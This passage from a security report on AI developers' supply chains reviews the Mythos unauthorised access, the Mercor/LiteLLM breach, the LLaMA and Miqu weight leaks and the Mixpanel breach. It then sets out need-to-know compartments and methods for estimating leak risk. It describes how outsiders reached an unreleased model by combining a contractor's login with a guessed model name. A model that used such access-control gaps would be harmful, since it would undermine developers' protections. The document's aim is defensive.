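The contractor's access made the model's name more useful. A server that hosts several models needs to check both who is sending a request and whether that person may use the model named in it. Suppose a contractor is allowed to rate answers from one model, and his requests include that model's name. If the server checks only his login, he can substitute another name and get answers from a model he wasn't assigned. An outside expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access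 to AI Security Tool Mythos* described the Mythos access similarly, as reportedly a matter of "just changing a model name".

The guess was probably easy, because Anthropic had announced the name "Claude Mythos Preview" that same day and anyone who knew the usual format had only a few variations to try. Without the format, the contractor might have needed many more attempts, and monitoring software can catch a long run of failed requests. The group also needed the contractor's access to use the address. A developer that reviewed each fact separately could have approved disclosing both, which is why operations security involves assessing facts in combination.

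Anthropic could have chosen unpredictable model names, but they wouldn't have stayed secret for long, because names also turn up in code, support tickets and screenshots. A stronger fix is to list the models each contractor's account may use and have the server refuse requests for any others. This would have worked regardless of what Mercor's thieves knew. If the server had also sent an alert whenever a contractor's account requested an unlisted model, Anthropic would have learned about the group on the first day.

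Anthropic also had some warning. Mercor had confirmed its breach by 2 April, five days before the Mythos launch, and Anthropic was already investigating it. Nobody could read terabytes of stolen files in five days, but Anthropic could have assumed that whatever Mercor knew about its systems was now public, and checked whether any of it would help somebody reach the new model.

### The Mercor breach

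Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other experts to write and check training material for AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was three years old and valued at $10 billion when it was attacked, and that its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The attack began two suppliers away from Mercor. In late March 2026 a group called TeamPCP exploited a badly configured automation script to compromise Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Through Trivy, it obtained the digital token used to publish new versions of LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their applications to AI services. TeamPCP then used the token to publish two malicious versions, which searched the computers they were installed on for passwords and for keys to cloud accounts and AI services, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via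 LiteLLM Compromise* (2026).

Mercor was one of thousands of affected firms, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary. Mercor said it had quickly found and removed the malicious code. But any password the code had already stolen would keep working until someone changed it.

An extortion group called Lapsus$ then offered 4 terabytes of Mercor's data for auction. It posted samples that included Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI talking to contractors, according to Infinity Compliance, citing a TechCrunch report. Nobody has publicly established how Lapsus$ got the data, though the obvious explanation is that it used credentials collected by the malicious LiteLLM versions.

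It's also unclear how much of the data belonged to AI developers. According to Fortune, there were unconfirmed reports that the thieves had customers' datasets and details of the customers' secret projects. This material would be sensitive because a developer that commissions training data has to tell the contractor which skills it wants to improve, what a good answer looks like and how to score a bad one. A competitor could use those instructions to copy part of the training method and to see where the developer thinks its model is weak. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) therefore treated training methods as the most valuable thing at stake, ahead of the personal data behind a class action covering more than 40,000 people.

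Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the breach, and other developers began reconsidering theirs, according to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of a WIRED report. OpenAI kept its projects running while it checked whether the thieves had its proprietary data, and said the breach didn't affect its users' data, according to Benzinga. Anthropic also investigated. None of the three is known to have said publicly what it lost. If Bloomberg's account of the Mythos incident is right, Anthropic's naming formats were among the first losses to have a visible consequence.

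OpenAI was still using Mercor months later. In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations and criticising the model's answers, in work that Mercor organised through a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles. OpenAI hides users' names from these contractors and filters out other personal details, though it admits that the filter misses some. 404 Media based the story partly on internal documents, which gave the project's code name, Project Lily, and showed that OpenAI wanted its model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*. Some of OpenAI's training instructions had therefore reached journalists, although no hacking was reported. OpenAI couldn't withhold those instructions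 from the contractors as it did users' names, because they needed them to do the work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta presumably had no contract with the makers of Trivy, and may not have known that Mercor used LiteLLM. They could still have limited the damage. As with Foxconn's old manuals, a developer can require a contractor to delete the instructions for finished projects, and can leave its internal names for models and systems out of anything it sends. These measures would not have kept the attackers out of Mercor, but would have left them with less to sell.

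### Model weights that recipients passed on

In two older cases, the developer itself handed over the weights (a model's learned numbers). Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023. It gave copies to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* called this the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the public.

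Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of releasing the model. Meta could check who researchers were before approving them, but it couldn't control what they did with the file afterwards, and a single leak was enough to make the model public. Suppose a developer gives copies to 1,000 people, each of whom has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Better vetting lowers the risk per person, but giving copies to more people can easily cancel the gain.

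Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both approaches. Most of the public still had no easy access to the model, but anyone determined to misuse it could get a copy.

Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers query the model through an online service or run it in a restricted environment hosted by Meta. In the letter, published by Hawley (2023), they conceded that a full copy allows some research that a closed service doesn't. Studies that alter the weights or examine them directly do need a full copy. But researchers can test for bias, toxic comments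 and false answers, the problems Meta had said it wanted help with, by asking the model questions and reading its replies. Meta could have offered that kind of access by default and given full copies only to projects that needed them.

The second case involved Mistral, a French AI company. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model took instructions in Mistral's usual format and scored close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on one test. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

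The leaked copy was quantised, or compressed, to run on cheaper hardware, which made it easier for both the customer and strangers to use. It also carried a watermark, a hidden signal that can help a developer recognise its own model. The watermark didn't stop the employee from uploading the file, and Mensch didn't say whether it had led Mistral to the customer.

Mensch joked on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". He said the model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so the company could start working with customers quickly. A leak of a developer's newest model would be much more serious.

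Both models are now far behind the frontier, and the two leaks are weak evidence of how carefully developers guard their best weights today. But weights can still leak this way wherever a developer gives an outside firm a copy to run. Neither leaker had to get the file past a limit on outbound traffic, because the developer had already sent it out. A chip company may legitimately ask for a copy of a new model to tune its software, and it would then hold a copy that could leak, as Mistral's customer did. Protected hosting is meant to let such a firm run the model without being able to copy it.

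### A breach that cost OpenAI less

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to measure how software developers used the website where they manage their OpenAI accounts. In November 2025, hackers broke into some of Mixpanel's systems using a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). The hackers exported a dataset that included information about OpenAI's users.

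OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the data that may have been stolen: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and account or organisation numbers. The thieves got no conversations, passwords, payment details or keys to OpenAI's services. OpenAI has an interest in making the loss sound small, and it had to clarify in December that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users. But the list is plausible, because a company that counts website visits has no use for the contents of conversations.

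The loss was therefore limited to what Mixpanel held. It could have been smaller if Mixpanel had counted visits using a random number for each user, with OpenAI keeping the list that matched numbers to people. The names and addresses allowed the thieves to write convincing messages to people who hold keys to OpenAI's services, and OpenAI warned its users to expect this. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 8 or 9 November, depending on the account, but OpenAI didn't receive the affected dataset until 25 November, so for about two weeks the thieves may have known more about the stolen data than OpenAI did. OpenAI told the public on 26 November.

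OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and announced wider security reviews of its suppliers. It was less strict with Mercor, although the Mercor breach may have exposed much more valuable information, probably because a large network of doctors and lawyers who can write training data is harder to replace than a source of website statistics. Threatening to end a contract is least effective against suppliers that a developer can't easily replace, and these often hold its most sensitive information.

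### What each recipient needed

| Recipient | What its task required | What it had | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractor | Presumably only the models assigned to it | Access that apparently extended to Mythos | Use of the model |
| Mercor | Instructions and data for current projects | Material from several rival developers; how much is unknown | 4 terabytes, according to the thieves |
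| Researchers approved for LLaMA | Answers from the model, or for some studies the weights | Full copies of the weights | The weights |
| Mistral's early-access customer | A chance to try the model | A quantised, watermarked copy | The weights |
| Mixpanel | Counts of what visitors did on a website | Those counts, plus names and email addresses | Names, email addresses and browsing details |

In four of these cases, the recipient apparently had more access than its task required, and the developer could have known this beforehand without predicting who would attack or how. The attackers in the Mythos case were hobbyists, and the person who leaked Mistral's model seems to have been an enthusiast, so a developer that planned only for criminals and spies would have overlooked both.

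Mercor is the difficult case because, although some of what it held may have been unnecessary, an expert can't write good training data without knowing what the developer is trying to teach the model. A chip designer also needs sensitive information during co-design. Developers couldn't withhold everything sensitive from suppliers like these without giving up the work. The developer has to decide which details the job requires, and whether any one firm, or any one person in it, needs to see all of them.

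## Deciding what each supplier needs to know, and keeping the pieces apart

A developer needs suppliers, but it can choose how much each one learns, in what form and for how long. The usual rule is need-to-know, under which a person or firm receives only the information its task requires. Foxconn probably didn't need its old rack manuals, nor Mixpanel its list of names, and perhaps nobody ever decided that the two firms should hold them. Sending a whole file is quicker than working out which page the recipient needs, and the recipient then keeps the file until someone deletes it.

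### Six steps before each disclosure

A developer can follow the same six steps each time it decides what to share with a supplier: list the assets, rate the harm of exposing each one, state the supplier's task, find the least revealing form of the information that lets the supplier do that task, set an expiry date, and record the release.

The list should include the sensitive facts each file reveals, as well as the file itself. A shipping schedule for server racks reveals the size of an order, the location of a data centre and the month when new computing capacity will come online. A developer that lists only "shipping schedule" may rate it as harmless.

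To rate the harm, the developer can use some of the traits by which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights. The harm is greater if an insight works on many kinds of model and hardware, or stays useful for a long time. Observability lowers the harm, because hiding a technique from a supplier achieves little once outsiders can work it out from the product's behaviour. Ratings therefore change over time. The longest request that an unreleased model can handle might deserve a high rating until the developer advertises it, and none afterwards.

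It helps to write down the supplier's task as a decision the supplier has to make. For example, an assembler might ask for a copy of the model to test finished racks. But to decide whether a rack keeps working under full load, it needs only a proxy workload, which is a program that works the hardware as hard as the model would.

The least revealing way to share information is often to give the supplier an upper limit instead of an exact figure, or an answer instead of the document that contains it. The developer can also let a supplier's engineer read a document on the developer's computer instead of sending a copy. Thiergart and colleagues similarly suggest that the developer can combine results and extract only the necessary information before data leaves the protected area around a model. Before choosing a reduced form, someone should consider what might break, or who might be hurt, if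 the supplier never learns the rest.

At level 4 of their five security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include copies that expire automatically after a set time or when a project ends. A losing bidder's copy can expire on the day the contract goes to someone else, but a foundry needs a chip's layout for as long as it makes the chip. Automatic expiry works for files that open only through the developer's software. It doesn't work for printed drawings or photographs of a screen, so the developer has to rely on the supplier's promise to destroy those.

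The record of each release should give the version, recipients, reason, approver and expiry date, so that the next approver can see what the same supplier already has. The full record is also a target for theft because it shows who holds what, so only a few people should be able to read all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the list that links code words to their contents as sensitive, presumably for the same reason.

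### An invented order for 7,200 accelerators

Suppose a developer orders 7,200 accelerators of its own design. A chip partner turns the specification into a finished design and has a foundry make the chips. An assembler builds them into 100 racks of 72. A building operator leases the developer a hall and supplies power and cooling, but never touches the machines. Each rack draws 130 kilowatts, so together they need 13 megawatts.

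| Information | Chip partner | Assembler | Building operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Never | Never | Never |
| Sizes of the model's calculations | Reduced: ranges that would fit several possible models | Never | Never |
| Chip layout | Full | Reduced: outside dimensions, electrical connections and heat output | Never |
| Board and rack drawings | Reduced: the area around the chip | Full | Reduced: size, weight, power and cooling connections |
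| Software for testing racks | Never | Reduced: a proxy workload | Never |
| Power draw | Reduced: a limit for each chip | Full, for each rack | Full, for the hall, including sudden swings |
| Size of the order | Full, in chips | Full, in racks | Reduced: the racks for its own hall |
| Destination | Never | Reduced: the address of a freight depot | Full |
| Purpose | Reduced: running finished models, without saying which | Never | Never |

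Most of the "never" entries cost nothing. A building operator does its job equally well without knowing what the chip looks like inside.

The reduced entries take more effort and cost more. If the developer asks for a chip that could run models twice as large as any it plans, the partner may add memory that nobody uses. The partner's engineers may also say that a range is too wide to design for. The developer can then narrow that one range and record the change, which is better than giving up and sending the model's full specification.

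In this order, the assembler ships the racks to a depot instead of the usual route straight to the data centre, and the developer's own carrier collects them there. A thief who steals the assembler's order book therefore doesn't learn where the machines are. The extra stop adds cost and increases the risk of damage to the racks. It would also be pointless if the developer had already announced the site in a press release, so the destination needs a harm rating before anyone hires a carrier.

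### How harmless facts add up

None of the three suppliers can tell from its own documents how much computing power is in that hall. The chip partner and the assembler know the size of the order but not where it went, and the building operator doesn't know what is inside the racks. Someone who combined their facts could quickly divide the operator's 13 megawatts by the assembler's 130 kilowatts per rack to get 100 racks, then multiply by 72 accelerators per rack to get 7,200. A competitor who also knew the speed of one chip could then estimate how large a model the hall can run and for how many users.

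Operations security is the practice of finding and hiding small facts that an adversary could combine to infer a secret. The people who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly combined a naming habit with a contractor's login similarly. NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 Standard builds on, extends the practice to suppliers in control SR-7.

myctrl.tools' *SR-7 Supply Chain Operations Security* reproduces SR-7's list of sensitive information. The list includes the identities of users and suppliers, what users use a system for, security and privacy requirements, configurations, suppliers' processes, design specifications, and the results of tests and evaluations. A developer would guard its design specifications anyway, but might not think to guard the identities of users and suppliers.

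A buyer's name matters because an attacker who wants to tamper with a particular customer's hardware has to know which delivery is going to that customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount press reports from 2015 that a unit of the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices on their way to Syria's telecommunications company, implanted malicious software and sent them on. The implants reportedly gave the agency access to the country's mobile network.

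An attacker can use suppliers' names to decide where to begin. The planners of Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, attacked five vendors before reaching their target, according to the same RAND report. Frontier developers often announce their chip partners, so it's too late to hide those names. But it may still be worth keeping other suppliers' names private, such as that of the firm that services the cooling pumps.

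SR-7 also covers potential suppliers. If a developer asks three chip designers to bid, the two that lose will still have whatever it sent them, and they may soon be bidding for a rival's business. The developer can send all three a rough outline and share the detailed requirements only with the winner.

The control offers two main ways to limit what suppliers learn. The organisation can withhold information about its work, as in the invented order, or buy through an intermediary that hides who will use the goods or what for. An intermediary is useful for things that many companies buy, such as network equipment or door locks, because the seller then can't tell which order is the developer's.

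An intermediary is much less useful for custom accelerators, because the chip partner has to discuss the developer's models with the developer. Very few companies order thousands of AI chips of their own design, so the partner could often guess the customer anyway. An intermediary also gathers information that the developer was trying to keep separate. A single purchasing agent that handles the chips, the racks and the lease could do the calculation above with information it already has.

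SR-7's main instruction has a blank where each organisation lists its own measures. A developer could comply on paper with a very short list, so the control is more useful for reminding developers what to consider than for testing whether they are safe.

### What the SL5 Standard leaves out

Thiergart and colleagues list nine supply-chain controls in the first version of the SL5 Standard. SR-7 isn't among them, but that doesn't mean they rejected it, because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare. They write that SL5 also requires many controls outside the document, including most of those in existing high-security baselines.

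There's a good case for treating SR-7 as one of those measures. A chip specification that a developer sends out in 2026 may well still be in its suppliers' files in 2028 or 2029, the task force's target for SL5. A developer that starts late on a shielded building can spend more to speed up construction, but it can't take back information that a losing bidder read three years earlier.

Six of the nine controls refer to a longer NIST guide for details. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) opens with the risks of malicious, counterfeit and badly made products. One of its six sample scenarios concerns industrial espionage, but a security team that starts from these documents will probably think first about the risks in products it receives.

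The supplier inventory, another of the nine controls, is a convenient place to correct this. It records each direct supplier, its products, the project that uses them and how critical that project is. With an added column for the information each supplier holds, it could also serve as the record of releases.

Another control in the list, buying critical components from several sources, can make secrecy harder. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to do this where they can, so that losing one supplier does less damage. But a second source usually needs the same drawings as the first, which creates another place for them to leak. That extra risk is worth taking for power cables, whose drawings reveal little, but it may well not be for a chip specification.

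### From a manager's judgement to separate suppliers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to show how a developer can tighten need-to-know restrictions in stages. One team has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on another team chooses training data and needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no barriers in place, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop.

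At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the leader of the recipe team. He sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data and keeps the recipe within the team. This barrier depends only on the managers' judgement and the company's habits, but a hacker who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe.

Level 3 turns the habit into a system of compartments, each a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people and its own barriers to other compartments. Each compartment has a meaningless code word and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company's login system enforces the list. The researcher still gets a summary, but this time through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything before. If a spy on the staff asks for material from many compartments, there is a record of the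 requests.

At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even someone who controls every computer in the researcher's compartment can't read the recipe team's files. Two people have to approve the summary. The researcher's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked, and the operating system keeps track of any file she makes from it.

Level 5 also separates people and purchases. The two teams work in different shielded buildings, and the researcher doesn't know who is on the other team. Two people carry the summary across on removable media. The company also uses separate procurement channels for its most sensitive compartments, with different vendors, manufacturing sources or cloud accounts, so an adversary who compromises one supply chain shouldn't be able to reach every compartment through it.

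These levels were designed for insights inside a developer, and not all of the measures work equally well with outside firms. Level 2 is easy to apply to suppliers. The developer names one person to answer each supplier's questions, and that person sends answers instead of files.

Level 3 is especially useful with a chip partner that also works for the developer's rivals. The developer can insist that the compartment's access list name individual engineers, so that working for the partner isn't enough to get access. It can also ask that those engineers stay off rival projects for a while after they leave the developer's project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods at level 5 for staff who move between a developer's own compartments, and the case for one seems clearer when an engineer moves between two rival customers.

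The boundaries should depend on what each supplier does. One suggested boundary separates existing capabilities from future research directions. It would be useful for an assembler, which can build current racks without knowing about future ones. A chip partner often works on hardware for models that don't exist yet, so the developer can't use this boundary with it.

Separate keys help less once information leaves the developer. If each supplier's shared folder has its own key, someone who breaks into the assembler's systems can't use the assembler's key to open the chip partner's folder. But the assembler has to decrypt a drawing to use it, and after that the drawing is only as safe as the assembler's computers. The developer can keep more control by giving the supplier's staff developer-managed computers, though a factory is unlikely to accept separate machines from every customer.

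Separate procurement channels are the hardest to arrange. A developer can easily hire two construction firms or two network suppliers, but advanced chips come from a small number of designers and foundries. Even if the developer buys chips from two designers, the same foundry may make both, and it would then have the most complete information about both chips.

A developer's internal AI tools can also breach its compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access may show people information they have no permission to see. An assistant that can search all of a developer's correspondence with suppliers could answer the question about the hall in one reply. Such an assistant should only be able to retrieve what the person using it is allowed to see.

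### What dividing a secret does to the odds

The benefit of sharing a secret with fewer firms can be estimated using assumed figures. Suppose 20 firms hold the same secret, and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. By the same arithmetic as for the researchers who received LLaMA, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The result depends heavily on the assumed chance per firm, rising from 18% if that chance is 1% to 88% if it is 10%.

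If the developer tells four firms instead of 20, the chance of a leak within a year falls from 64% to 19%. But if those four must keep the secret for five years, the chance rises to 64% again, because four firms have as many opportunities to leak in five years as 20 firms have in one. Limiting how long a secret must be kept can therefore protect it as much as telling fewer suppliers.

Dividing the secret reduces the risk more. Suppose the developer gives one half to each of two independent firms. The chance that both halves leak in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, compared with 5% if one firm held everything. The relative advantage shrinks over time, because a half that leaks in the first year is still exposed when the other leaks in the fourth. Over five years, the chance of losing both halves is about 5%, compared with about 23% for an undivided secret.

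Now suppose both firms send their files to the same test laboratory, which has a 1% yearly chance of exposing both halves. The chance of losing both in a year rises from 0.25% to about 1.25%, and the laboratory accounts for roughly four-fifths of it. Even if both firms became perfectly secure, the 1% would remain, so the developer would gain more by sending one half to a different laboratory.

The shared weak point could be a laboratory, a file-transfer service, a cloud account or a piece of software like LiteLLM, which exposed thousands of firms in the same attack. The developer often can't see these connections unless it asks both suppliers who else handles its files.

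Dividing a secret between two firms can also increase the expected harm from leaks. If each firm independently has a 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 9.75%. Whether division is worthwhile depends on *f*, the harm from losing one half as a fraction of the harm from losing both. On that scale, the expected harm is 0.05 if one firm holds everything. If two firms hold half each, it is 0.095*f* + 0.0025, because the chance that exactly one leaks is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 and the chance that both leak is 0.05 × 0.05. Division therefore reduces the expected harm only when *f* is below 0.5.

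So the division helps only if one half does less than half the harm of the whole, or less than about 40% if the halves also pass through the shared laboratory. An encryption key passes this test easily, because a developer can split it so that one part is useless without the other. A list of the model's calculation sizes probably fails, because either half would show an expert what kind of model it was. Dividing information by task usually makes more sense, as in the invented order, where the assembler knows what is in the racks and the operator knows where they are.

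Both calculations assume that the firms leak independently. If one attack can expose all 20 firms together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than 64%, but the chance of losing both halves of a divided secret is higher than 0.25%. In the worst case, where the two firms holding the halves always leak together, that chance is 5%.

### The price of not knowing

Barriers to sharing information slow work down. Suppose a chip project raises 20 questions that the engineers must settle one after another, and each answer needs two working days of review. That adds 40 working days, about a fifth of the nine months OpenAI counted between design and production for its Jalapeño chip. A developer can avoid much of the delay by agreeing in advance which kinds of question its engineers may answer on the spot, and reviewing only the rest.

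Suppliers that can't see each other's work also duplicate it. If the assembler and the chip partner each have to simulate how heat moves through a rack, the developer pays for two simulations. If one finds a mistake in a shared assumption, the other may never hear of it. Somebody at the developer has to see both suppliers' work to catch these problems, and that person becomes a more attractive target than anyone at either supplier.

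Withholding information can also be dangerous. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, enriched uranium at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where most workers didn't know what the uranium was for. Richard Feynman, a physicist at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, told the story in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution, and learned that they planned to handle the enriched material the same way. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that a chain reaction can start with far less uranium in water, because water slows neutrons down. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people.

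Los Alamos sent Feynman to sort this out. He argued that a list of safe quantities wouldn't be enough, because the staff couldn't follow a set of rules unless they understood how the danger arose. He explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned the plant. Feynman told this story 30 years later and enjoyed a good anecdote, so some of the details may be embellished.

His argument is a serious objection to giving suppliers only limits and summaries. Someone who knows the reason for a rule may recognise situations that its author didn't foresee. A building operator who knows only that a hall draws up to 13 megawatts might not expect thousands of chips to start and stop together, which would make the load jump within seconds. So the operator in the invented order learns about the swings as well as the maximum, even though their pattern gives some indication of what the machines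 are doing. Feynman made the plant safer without explaining how to build a bomb, and a developer can usually explain a hazard without describing its model.

RAND's experts strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic insights requires sophisticated compartments, but they disagreed sharply about measures that would seriously hurt productivity, collaboration or company culture. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether the benefits justified the expense for a particular organisation.

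The group was probably better at judging the benefits than the drawbacks. RAND counted four experts in security engineering and four in security leadership among the 20 participants, but only one in AI research. Researchers would bear most of the lost time, so a panel with more of them might have been less willing to accept it. RAND also counted only one expert in supply-chain attacks, which is another reason to be careful about applying the levels to suppliers.

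Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at level 3, though no worse than what security-conscious defence contractors already accept. They think levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a company operates. They single out the level 5 rule that nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. This rule would be especially damaging to co-design, which consists largely of combining knowledge about chips and models.

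Withholding information from other suppliers does much less harm. Assemblers and building operators lose almost nothing if the developer never mentions its models, so strict limits on what they learn are hard to argue against. The same limits on a chip partner could result in a worse chip, so the developer has to describe in some detail what its models need from the hardware while revealing as little as possible about the models.

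## Giving chip designers useful workload data without the model

The chip partner in the invented order received ranges of calculation sizes that would fit several possible models. A real partner will often ask for more, because it has to settle the chip's memory, arithmetic circuits and connections many months before anyone can run a model on it. Large technology companies often respond by giving selected partners a spreadsheet of representative model parameters under a non-disclosure agreement, according to *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Meta and other organisations. The spreadsheet is a poor compromise because it discloses the model's dimensions but doesn't let the partner reproduce the workload exactly.

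### What a chip designer needs to know

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies one grid of numbers by another. A chip designer needs the sizes of these grids, because a circuit that handles blocks 256 numbers wide needs two passes for a grid 300 wide, and most of the circuit is idle during the second. The designer also needs the number formats, since a circuit for 4-bit numbers takes up much less space on the chip than one for 16-bit numbers.

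The memory has to hold the weights and, for each user, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Suppose a model has 64 billion parameters (individual learned numbers), each one byte long. Its weights fill 64 gigabytes, and the hardware has to read nearly all of them again for each token (a word or part of a word) in a user's response. If the response-time target is 50 tokens per second, the memory must deliver about 3.2 terabytes per second. When one chip can't do this alone, several share the model, and the designer needs to know how much data they exchange and how long each can wait for the others.

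The designer rarely needs trained weights for this, because multiplying random numbers takes as long as multiplying trained ones. *Mystique* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built at Meta that relies on this to replay recorded AI workloads with random values. It reports that the values rarely affected speed. One exception was looking up entries in a large table, where speed depends on which entries the program requests.

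Mixture-of-experts models are a similar exception. Each layer in these models contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A router with random weights would distribute the tokens differently from a trained one, so different chips would become overloaded. The developer can measure the real distribution and program the stand-in to match it. Power use also depends partly on the values being processed, because a circuit uses more energy when more of its bits change.

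A chip designer's strongest reason to ask for trained weights is to test whether the model still answers well in a lower-precision number format. The developer can run that test on its own machines and tell the designer which formats are good enough.

### How much the dimensions reveal

The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is a stack of similar layers. Its width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes through them. In a standard layer, the attention part, which relates tokens to one another, has four square matrices, each of size width × width. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has two matrices of size width × (4 × width). Together these hold 4 + 8 = 12 times the width squared, so for the whole model:

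parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 therefore has about 64 billion parameters (12 × 80 × 8,192²). Meta's Llama 3 70B has these dimensions, and the estimate is about 9% below its real size. The formula leaves out the table that turns tokens into numbers, and Llama's layers differ slightly from the standard proportions. Even with a 9% error, a competitor could use the formula to estimate how large a rival's next model will be.

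In a mixture-of-experts model, the 8 in the sum applies to each expert. If each layer has eight full-size experts, its parameter count is 4 + (8 × 8) = 68 times the width squared, and the model has about 365 billion parameters. If the router chooses two experts for each token, only about 107 billion of those parameters are used to process it. A supplier that knew only the number of layers and the width, and assumed a standard transformer, would underestimate the total parameter count by a factor of almost six. To correct the estimate, it would need the number of experts, their size and how many each token uses.

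Detailed workload data can supply the missing numbers. In an example from Sridharan and colleagues, eight experts receive 1, 2, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 tokens, a total of 12. Their test input for the open model Mixtral 8x7B had six tokens. If the example comes from that test, each token went to two experts, which is how Mixtral works.

Hiding the model's dimensions may not help if the developer gives exact performance targets. A supplier that knows the chip needs 3.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth to generate 50 tokens per second for one user can calculate that each token requires reading 64 gigabytes, which suggests 64 billion parameters of one byte each. For a mixture-of-experts model, this calculation gives only the size of the part that processes each token.

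Communication between chips reveals how the developer divides the work. Sridharan and colleagues recorded a 5-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an older OpenAI design, as it trained on eight GPUs in three arrangements. The table shows the number of exchanges for each GPU.

| How the GPUs share the training | Direct messages between pairs | Gathering pieces from a group | Adding results and sharing out the pieces |
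|---|---|---|---|
| Each GPU holds a slice of every layer | 0 | 18,816 | 12,416 |
| Each GPU holds different layers | 136 | 0 | 0 |
| Each GPU handles different data and fetches weights as needed | 0 | 784 | 400 |

A supplier could tell these arrangements apart without labels. It could also recognise a mixture-of-experts model, because sending tokens to experts on different chips usually requires an "all-to-all" exchange, in which every chip in a group sends data to every other. The conventional language models in the study made none of these exchanges, while the mixture-of-experts models made between 512 and 1,728 per GPU.

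The supplier may also have to combine facts to work out the model's dimensions. For example, if one chip holds a slice of a matrix, the slice is 3,584 numbers wide, and the chip exchanges results within a group of eight chips, then the full matrix is probably 28,672 numbers wide. A network designer needs the group size and a circuit designer needs the slice size, so a developer can sometimes give each of them only the fact they need.

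### Substitutes for the real workload

The developer can choose from several substitutes, which the table lists roughly from most to least revealing.

| Substitute | What the supplier receives | How well it predicts performance | What the supplier can still infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real code with random weights | The complete program, which produces meaningless answers | Very closely, except where values matter | The architecture and any algorithmic insights in the code |
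| Isolated kernels | Programs for single operations | Well for each operation, but not for interactions | Some dimensions, number formats and programming tricks |
| Execution traces without names | A record of operations, their sizes and their order | Often within about 10% for the operations it covers | Model size, number of layers and division among chips |
| Synthetic programs | New code or traces with similar statistics | Depends on which statistics the developer measured | The balance between computing, memory and communication |
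| Public benchmarks | The name of a published test | Well only if the test resembles the real work | Which public model the developer considers similar |
| Ranges of sizes | Upper and lower limits | Well enough to set limits, but not to predict exact speed | The approximate size of planned models |

The order isn't strict, because a single inventive kernel could reveal more than a trace of an ordinary model, and a narrow range can reveal more than the name of a benchmark.

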